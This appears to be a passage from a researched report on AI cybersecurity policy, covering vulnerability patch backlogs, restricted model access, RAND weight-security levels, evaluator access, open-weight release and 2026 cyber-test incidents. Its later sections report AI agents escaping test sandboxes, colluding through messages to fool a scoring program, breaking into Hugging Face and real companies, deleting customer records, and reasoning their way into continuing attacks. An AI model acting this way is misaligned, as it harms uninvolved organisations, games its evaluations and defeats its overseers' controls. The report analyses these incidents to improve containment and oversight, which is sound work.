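The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The situation may be somewhat better than this, since Anthropic can miss patches released without a public notice, and maintainers will decide some flaws aren't worth fixing.

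By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. This checking is the slowest part of Anthropic's process because it requires people. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who asked for them. It still has many confirmed flaws that it has not had time to report, and attackers would want to steal that list.

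The security expert Bruce Schneier was scathing about the May update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The November figures still largely support his first complaint. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger so that readers can later check that the details have not changed. VulnCheck examined the ledger after five months, found many discrepancies, and said that infrequent bulk updates had made its dates misleading. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

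Schneier's claim about Mythos is harder to judge. The model's success in AISI's simulated attack counts against the claim, but breaking into a network is a different task from finding flaws in source code. Outside evidence suggests that flaw-finding increased across the industry. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that published high- and critical-severity flaws rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record after Anthropic announced the model. Other models and researchers may have contributed to that rise.

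More patches also give attackers more to study, so a hospital that is slow to install them may end up worse off than before.

### How long is the head start?

AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks gives a rough length for the head start. It can also be expressed as a difference in ability. If the length of task that open models can complete also doubles every 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of between

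2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

This is a useful advantage, though not an overwhelming one.

Defenders who join late get a shorter head start. A head start of 4 to 7 months from 7 April gave the original Glasswing partners until between early August and early November. The organisations that joined on 2 June had 56 days less, or two to five months. Each new restricted model provides another head start, but only for organisations that have already passed the vetting.

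Attackers may not have to wait for open models. By May, GPT-5.5 could also finish AISI's simulated attack. That month, Google's security researchers confirmed that a criminal had used a leading AI model to find an unknown flaw and build a working exploit for it, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Restricted access should make copying harder, since vetting makes it difficult to open thousands of fake accounts. This protection weakens as the model's developer admits more users or releases a version to the public.

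The head start has to be long enough for defenders to write a patch and install it. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found. They had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it if it is still unpatched.

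On the 30-day patching schedule from the hospital example, the share of servers still open when attackers catch up is:

| When a defender finds the flaw | Time to write the patch | 4-month head start | 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2 weeks | 8% | 1% |
| First day | 90 days | 48% | 6% |
| After 56 days | 2 weeks | 30% | 4% |
| After 56 days | 90 days | 100% | 21% |

With a seven-month lead, most servers are safe in every case. With a four-month lead, the result depends heavily on how fast people work, and in the bottom row attackers catch up before a patch exists. The table also assumes that the defender finds the flaw and that someone writes a patch within 90 days, which is optimistic given the open-source backlog.

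Repair therefore limits the benefit of the head start much more than discovery does. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP say organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Funding repairs might do more good than giving another hundred users access to Mythos. Anthropic has gone some way towards this with a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

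### Who chooses, and who is left out

Differential access gives AI companies a lot of power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a competitor without the model could not offer its customers the same searches.

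Almost any sensible list would still have put Apple, Microsoft and Linux near the top, because so many people run their software. The choice is less arbitrary now that Anthropic publishes criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but the company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running such large security projects. That body could also decide who gets access, which would address the complaint better than criteria that a company writes and applies itself.

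Small organisations can get Defense Access quickly, but from 15 December 2026 applicants need phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use long-lived access keys. These precautions are reasonable, but the organisations that most need help are often the least able to take them. Red Team Access excludes individuals, and a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

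A hospital can get help without joining, because Anthropic allows approved firms to use Claude on a customer's behalf as long as the customer receives only finished work, not the model's raw output. This is close to the idea of attack simulations on request, but the hospital has to pay the firm. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised use, but doesn't guarantee funding.

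Organisations in poorer countries have the same difficulties, and some have additional ones. The Next Web reported that Glasswing's expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, including large companies such as Samsung. A power company in a country that has poor relations with the US would have to pass a review involving the US government to get Specialized Access.

The best reply is that people benefit from repairs even if they never use the model. Everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes, wherever they live. This works for software used around the world, but it does much less for a national tax system or a hospital program that a small local supplier wrote, because no Glasswing partner has any reason to search them for flaws.

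### When vetting fails

A vetted organisation can employ a dishonest tester or lose its login to a thief. Imagine that each organisation has a 1% chance every year of letting an attacker use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% with 50 organisations, and

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% with 200.

The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that including more defenders leads to more failures. Even with careful vetting, a large programme should expect some.

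The harm from each one also depends on the model. An attacker using a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra without safeguards could do serious damage in a weekend. A stolen login is still much less dangerous than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account. Anthropic reduces what a thief can do by limiting the number of users and making access keys expire within seven days.

A provider can close an account for misuse only if someone notices the misuse. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it keep records of their requests, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can stay in the programme without those records. The exemption protects confidential code, but it also removes much of the evidence that would reveal a thief or a dishonest employee.

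### Government users

Axios reports that governments are among the organisations with access. Some government agencies both protect networks and break into foreign ones. Such an agency could honestly pass every identity check and then use the model to attack another country. Anthropic requires testers to have authority over the systems they test, but an intelligence agency might decide that its own country's law gives it that authority. Vetting offers little protection against this because it is designed to catch impostors.

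One argument for admitting a powerful state's agencies is that the state could attack without help from Anthropic or OpenAI, and its hospitals and power grids need protection like any others. This is a good argument for admitting agencies that only defend those systems, but a weaker one for agencies that also carry out attacks, since a better model could still make their attacks cheaper or more frequent. A developer could restrict these agencies to Defense Access and insist on keeping records, but a government may be unwilling to let a private company watch its security work.

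Cutting off an agency that broke the rules could also hurt the AI company that does it. Anthropic was earlier put on a national security blacklist for refusing some military uses.

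## How can model weights be protected, shared and examined?

A developer can close the account of a customer or government agency that misuses a model, but it can't cut off someone who holds a copy of the weights. The holder can run the copy on their own chips, without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the weights, because the holder can always make another copy.

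Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would have paid for more than 200 million tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

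Weights are still easier to protect than know-how. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes and few people need to read them directly, while ideas about how to build models can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as a later RAND report points out. So a rival that could afford the training could build a similar model even if the weights were perfectly secure.

### RAND's five security levels

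RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then listed 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Others include dishonest suppliers, physical break-ins, signals that leak from isolated computers, and bribery or blackmail of staff.

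The experts scored each route's feasibility for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight routes scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, which are mainly states. A company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook these eight routes.

Each of RAND's five security levels (SLs) is the protection needed against one class of attacker:

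| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted interfaces | 2 |
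| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site | 8 |

Multiple layers of security matter because a good attacker will get past some of them. If we assume an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each layer, two layers let through 25% of attempts, four let through about 6%, and eight let through about 0.4%. This calculation works only if the layers are independent. They aren't independent if one administrator can switch off all eight, because an attacker then needs to recruit only that administrator.

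The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the levels meant to stop states. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Because most state operations never become public, RAND suspects its scores understate the danger, but the same secrecy makes this hard to check.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. One obstacle is that companies often use the weights commercially. A company can keep a research model on isolated computers, but a model that answers questions from hospitals needs an outside connection.

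### Copies, people and chips

Protecting model weights starts with knowing where all the copies are. Even if the main copy is secure, an attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten backup on a less secure server, so RAND recommends keeping them on a small number of closely monitored systems.

RAND's experts disagreed more about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A hardened interface can reduce the conflict by letting researchers test a model without opening the weights file. A researcher sends instructions to a program that can read the weights, and the program returns only the result. The security team can then concentrate on checking that one small program.

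Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to do calculations. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, which can also prove what code it is running. Someone who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, though RAND did not think it ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

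Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps in March 2026, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor instead of the AI chip. Makers of AI chips also don't promise protection against someone who physically attacks the hardware. Better chips take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to tell manufacturers now what they will need.

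Insiders are harder to stop because their work requires some access. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, from basic background checks to interviews with employees and their references. Sensitive operations would need approval from two people. They also treat a misbehaving AI model as a possible insider, since it might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

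### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Outbound limits make use of the one physical disadvantage of stealing weights, which is their size. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and the network lets out at most one megabyte, or 10^6 bytes, each second. Copying them out takes

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The protection depends on both the limit and the size of the file. GPT-J, the early open model that takes up 12 gigabytes, is a useful comparison:

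| Outbound limit | Time for 12 gigabytes | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 3.3 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 13.9 days | 3.2 years |

With a limit of one megabyte a second, the security team has more than a week to notice the theft of the larger model. If nobody is watching, the limit only delays the thief. The limit must also apply to all copies combined, because a thief with access to ten servers could otherwise work ten times as fast. A thief could also save time by rounding the weights to make a smaller file, though the model would lose some quality.

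The limit on outbound data also has to leave enough bandwidth for customers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so one megabyte a second carries about 250,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second per user, that is enough for 5,000 users at once. A popular service needs much more, especially if it produces images or video. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed strongly about outbound limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

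A thief already inside the system might also hide pieces of the weights in apparently normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a server send messages only in reply to requests, and checking who made each request. Software can also check whether the model would have produced those answers, but *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that this can only reduce the leakage, not eliminate it, because any working server has to send answers.

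Thiergart and colleagues want a stricter limit, built into the hardware, around "weight enclaves". Each enclave would sit in one building on an isolated network and run only approved code. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. The limit would be a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several sites, because the chips at each site have to keep exchanging large amounts of data. In their draft, they acknowledge that such training might become impossible.

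### What companies claim, and who has checked

In May 2025, Anthropic said it was using more than 100 security controls to protect its weights, including approval by a second person and preliminary limits on outbound data. In early 2026, an Anthropic risk report described ten of them. For example, employees' computers run only approved software, and administrators have to log in again every hour.

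Anthropic says these controls protect against most criminals and corporate spies, but not against a state that specifically targets the company. They also don't cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people inside the company who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition is based on access, not skill, so it includes a disgruntled engineer whose job provides that access. RAND's SL3 should stop disgruntled employees, so Anthropic is claiming somewhat less than SL3.

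Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it adopted the protections. Before then, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company's 2026 policy is more ambitious for the industry. It recommends SL4, with protection against insiders including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

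Anthropic deserves credit for publishing limits that embarrass it, but almost all of this information comes from the company itself. A list of controls doesn't show how well they would withstand an attack, and outsiders seem to have published little evidence on that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight security among the components common to twelve companies' policies, but those policies are promises, and METR compared only their text.

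The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, based on an informed guess, not an audit. It also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows how people can get around a developer's own defences through a supplier.

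RAND's levels may also be out of date. Its experts judged what criminals could do in 2024, before AI models could complete AISI's simulated attacks. A gang with a strong open model might now manage some of what the experts thought only states could do. If so, SL3 would stop fewer gangs than RAND intended.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their draft starts with buildings and hardware because those take longest. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

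### Who else gets locked out

Government help with vetting could shut out foreign staff. US security clearances generally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. A company that adopted similar rules would lose some of its experts, even without any deemed-export restrictions. That loss might be worth it for the few jobs that need direct access to weights, but much harder to justify for a whole research department.

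Outside evaluators face a similar problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need for good assessments. The paper, from the British defence think tank RUSI and supported by Google, reports that access varies widely between companies, some of which give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

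The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to a model's internal components where appropriate. A draft of the code also used RAND's SL3 as a reference for security, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025). A company could provide both access and security, but the code doesn't define how much access is sufficient, so a company that dislikes scrutiny can cite security as a reason to offer very little.

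Tight security can also hide a developer's own misuse. Suppose executives at an AI company used a version of its model with no safeguards to look for flaws in a competitor's network. The requests would never leave the company, and the controls that kept thieves out would also keep outsiders from finding the evidence. Requiring a second employee's approval helps only if that employee is willing to refuse an executive.

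Internal monitoring doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic uses AI to check part of its employees' use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and the system raises about 10,000 flags a week. After further automated filtering, a researcher reviews summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. These checks are meant to catch a model that acts against its instructions, so they could miss one that follows bad instructions. Anthropic's security team watches separately for malicious staff, but that team also answers to the company. Letting an outside auditor inspect tamper-proof logs would be a stronger safeguard, and the auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights.

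### Examining weights without handing them over

Hurel and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each word, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights and the calculations that produce an answer.

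Black-box tests can show that a model refuses to write an exploit, but they can't reliably show why. The model might lack the skill, or it might refuse because of training that a thief could undo. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can test directly which is true. But Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change the weights as the riskiest kind of access, because a dishonest evaluator could tamper with the model.

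Those ratings summarise the views of experts at three workshops, and some of the threats are hypothetical, according to the paper. One of the leaks did happen, after Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

There are several ways to give evaluators access without repeating Meta's mistake:

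| Arrangement | What an evaluator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | How the model behaves | Little evidence of why, and a dishonest evaluator could train a copy on the answers |
| A developer's special interface | Some internal signals and the effects of fine-tuning | The developer decides what the interface shows |
| A secure room or remote system that blocks downloads | Potentially everything, including the weights | The developer may watch the tests or reject the evaluator's code |
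| Confidential-computing hardware | Potentially everything, with less exposure to whoever runs the server | Current chips have security gaps |
| A full copy | Everything | The developer can't get it back |

A secure room looks like the best compromise for the most dangerous models. An evaluator only needs to take out results, which are tiny compared with the weights. With an outbound limit of 10 kilobytes a second, a 10-megabyte file of results would take about 17 minutes to transfer. Over a two-day visit, a thief could take at most 1.7 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of a one-terabyte model. Outbound limits therefore suit evaluation better than they suit a busy commercial service.

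The room has to protect the evaluator's independence as well as the developer's secrets. An evaluator could check that the weights in the room match the model customers use by comparing digital fingerprints of the two. The developer needs to screen the evaluator's code for anything that could carry weights out, but it shouldn't be able to veto a test because the result might be embarrassing. An independent reviewer could settle disputes. This is easier than a treaty inspection because the developer has agreed to the visit.

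Hurel and colleagues suggest further controls, including security checks on evaluators, logs of each session and passwords that expire automatically. These precautions are sensible, but a university team may struggle to afford the staff and equipment they require. Governments or developers could help by paying for shared secure facilities.

### The case for open weights

Publishing the weights avoids all these arrangements. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and the developer no longer has any reason to guard its own copies.

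The biggest advantage of open models for defenders may be control. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so it never has to send a description of its unpatched flaws to anyone else. It doesn't need Anthropic's approval, and no company or government can switch the model off remotely. When the order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, nobody running an open model lost access to it.

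Researchers can inspect open models, repeat one another's experiments and try new safeguards without asking the developer. Open weights also help competition. A small security firm that can't join Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes can build a product on an open model, adapt the model to local software and keep using it if the developer raises prices or shuts down.

Many people use that freedom. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. The evidence of economic benefits is weaker, because Özcan and colleagues have to rely mainly on studies of open-source software and open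 science, whose benefits may not carry over to AI models.

### The case against

Published weights, like stolen ones, are outside the developer's safeguards. De Gregorio adds that investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a particular open model, because its users can avoid leaving any record of their activity.

Licences are a weak protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. Criminals have even less reason to respect a licence. Hurel and colleagues report that the maker of WormGPT, a tool sold for writing scam emails and malware, built it on GPT-J and claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware.

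Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that harmless-looking fine-tuning can do this, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapted a model to its own records, for example, could make it less safe without knowing.

In 2025, the evidence that open models would help attackers was still fairly weak. De Gregorio relies on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that scored over 90% on a test of offensive knowledge, but the test was multiple choice, so the score is weak evidence of practical skill. AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks is much stronger evidence. Özcan and colleagues had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025. That is reassuring about older models but is weak evidence about an open model that could match GPT-6 Astra.

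### Should release come in tiers?

Much of the dispute over releasing model weights is about marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with a released model than with other tools they already have. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It left open the possibility of later restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but open models have improved greatly since.

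Marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available, is a sound test for a single release. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, another release adds little danger. But each developer can use this test to justify a model slightly stronger than the last, and these small steps can add up to a large increase in risk without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable, so someone also has to judge the series as a whole.

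Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release a model based on evidence of its safety. Developers could fully release models that pose little extra risk and restrict more dangerous ones to users who meet certain conditions. De Gregorio would instead restrict particular abilities, such as consistently writing exploits for critical flaws. He suggests, for example, publishing most of a model but requiring identity checks for access to its most sensitive parts.

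Splitting a model this way would be attractive if it worked, but De Gregorio admits that it is technically difficult. It may be especially hard in computer security, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Someone with the published weights might also be able to train a missing skill back in.

Delaying release is more practical. A developer could let evaluators test the weights in a secure room, give vetted defenders several months to find and patch flaws, and then decide whether to publish. The developer can't undo publication, which is a good reason for caution when the evidence is unclear. Waiting still has drawbacks, particularly for hospitals and researchers who can't get into the restricted programme. It also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

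Any version of tiered release needs tests of what users can do with the weights, not just whether the model refuses harmful requests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. This suggests that most developers are not yet collecting the evidence that tiered release would require, though it doesn't show that the other models are dangerous, since the practices are the researchers' own proposal.

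Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to publish model weights. In the United States, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and export controls no longer list weights. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from many duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". De Gregorio complains that the law doesn't make clear whether a developer qualifies for the exemption by publishing weights alone or must publish its training data too. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to put safeguards in place before release, since they can do so little afterwards.

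## Can offensive abilities be tested safely beside ordinary research?

Before a developer decides how to release a model, someone has to test how well it can attack computers, usually by having it attack a target system. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong, and models broke into the systems of companies that were not involved in the testing.

### Why a good test resembles an attack

Leading AI companies have published policies that call for extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds two common thresholds for computer security. A model crosses the first if it would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it could carry out a whole attack by itself. Training compute is a poor guide to either ability, so companies have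 to test what the model can do.

If a test understates a model's ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. Testers therefore try to find the most the model can do. They switch off the classifiers that would block an attack, supply working tools and targets with real flaws, and may let the model work for much longer than a customer could. A criminal would want the same conditions. The main protection left is the isolation of the test environment, plus any caution the model learned in training.

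Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hephaestus*, argue that the test environment is part of the research method in computer security, because findings depend on both its containment and its realism. These aims often conflict. For example, cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack, since attackers look things up and download tools.

### What a cyber range shares with its surroundings

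In a typical test, the model works from a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, and tries to break into other machines on a simulated network, called a range. It passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text called a flag. A range based on the hospital scheduling program might contain a copy of the program that still lacks the check, along with invented patient files, one of which contains the flag.

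The patients are invented, but the range still runs on real computers and needs a network, logins, a source of software packages and staff. Sharing these with ordinary research is cheaper than duplicating them. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July incident, one sandbox system served both training and testing. Many sandboxes could install software from an internal package service with internet access, and they all used the same login for it. A model that attacked this service from inside a test was therefore attacking a system that other research relied on.

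Developers also share the testing with contractors, who can offer more varied scenarios than a developer could build alone. Each side must then know which connections the other has closed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began in ordinary training, before the cyber tests. In May, an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to get them by attacking the package service. Other agents began leaving one another messages there. OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

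| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package service during a cyber test | Staff traced an alert to the test but let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, tightened access and told its maker, JFrog |
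| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet a day after testing resumed | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face. It made the connection public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

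The agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took passwords for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories. They used a customer's account at another, unnamed company to store what they collected. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

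Independent researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program.

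Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

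Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The decision of 27 June looks the most serious. Staff knew that agents in a cyber test were using the package service to reach other systems, and they still had two weeks to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

A separate site for offensive tests would have made it harder for the agents to reach OpenAI's research cluster, but it would not have dealt with the agents in ordinary training, which had already learned to get around restrictions. Some of the agents in the July tests ran on a model that had trained during the weeks when it could reach the message board and the internet. Ordinary research therefore needs strong isolation too, at least when it involves models this capable.

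### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, the same day it stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

All four happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, the models responded very differently to signs that their targets were real:

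| Model | What it reached | What it did about the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Several outside systems | Broke in after it tried and failed to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's passwords and customer database, from which it deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security firm's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
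| Internal research model | One company's application, after it scanned about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it decided that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three organisations then known to be affected, but had trouble reaching the third. Neither of those two organisations had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and has since notified everyone affected by the fourth incident.

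A letter from US Rep. Casar's office complains that the earliest case then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The complaint seems fair, and the January case went unnoticed for even longer.

The first review found six harmful runs among the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful run is

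1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 4% in 1,000 runs, and

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100,000 ≈ 99% in 100,000.

The calculation treats runs as independent, but four of the six came from the same badly configured test. Most tests are probably less risky than the average, and a few are much more dangerous. Checking each test's connections before it starts should therefore prevent more harm than reading a random sample of records afterwards.

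In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It has since become more critical of the models, especially Mythos 5, which it says was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

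Part of the difficulty is that a good range contains convincing companies and websites, so a model told that everything is simulated has some reason to treat a real company as part of the simulation. As the simulation becomes more realistic, testers can rely less on the model to notice when it has left the range.

### AISI's live internet

Britain's AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for 122 runs of two cyber challenges. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*.

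According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It told the public on 4 August. Another independent tester reported cases the same day, and according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the attempts the two testers disclosed had succeeded.

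About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong. This can't be compared with the far lower rate in Anthropic's review, because all of AISI's agents had open internet access and most of Anthropic's probably did not. But AISI had time to reconsider whether its agents needed that access, since its test began four days after OpenAI's public warning.

### What each remedy protects, and what it costs

| Remedy | Likely effect on the 2026 incidents | Realism lost |
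|---|---|---|
| No internet, with a check before every run | Prevents Anthropic's and AISI's | Live websites, online services and new software |
| Separate logins and supporting services | Limits the damage at OpenAI | Very little |
| Clear scope and solvable tasks | Prevents some of them | Some of the freedom a real attacker has |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Could have cut all of them short | Little, except when it stops a run by mistake |
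| Prompt notice to anyone affected | Prevents none but limits the harm | None |

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked outside testers to keep cyber tests off the internet by default, with a connection only to the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the main test, under close human supervision. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet even through another service, and puts two independent layers of network controls around each sandbox.

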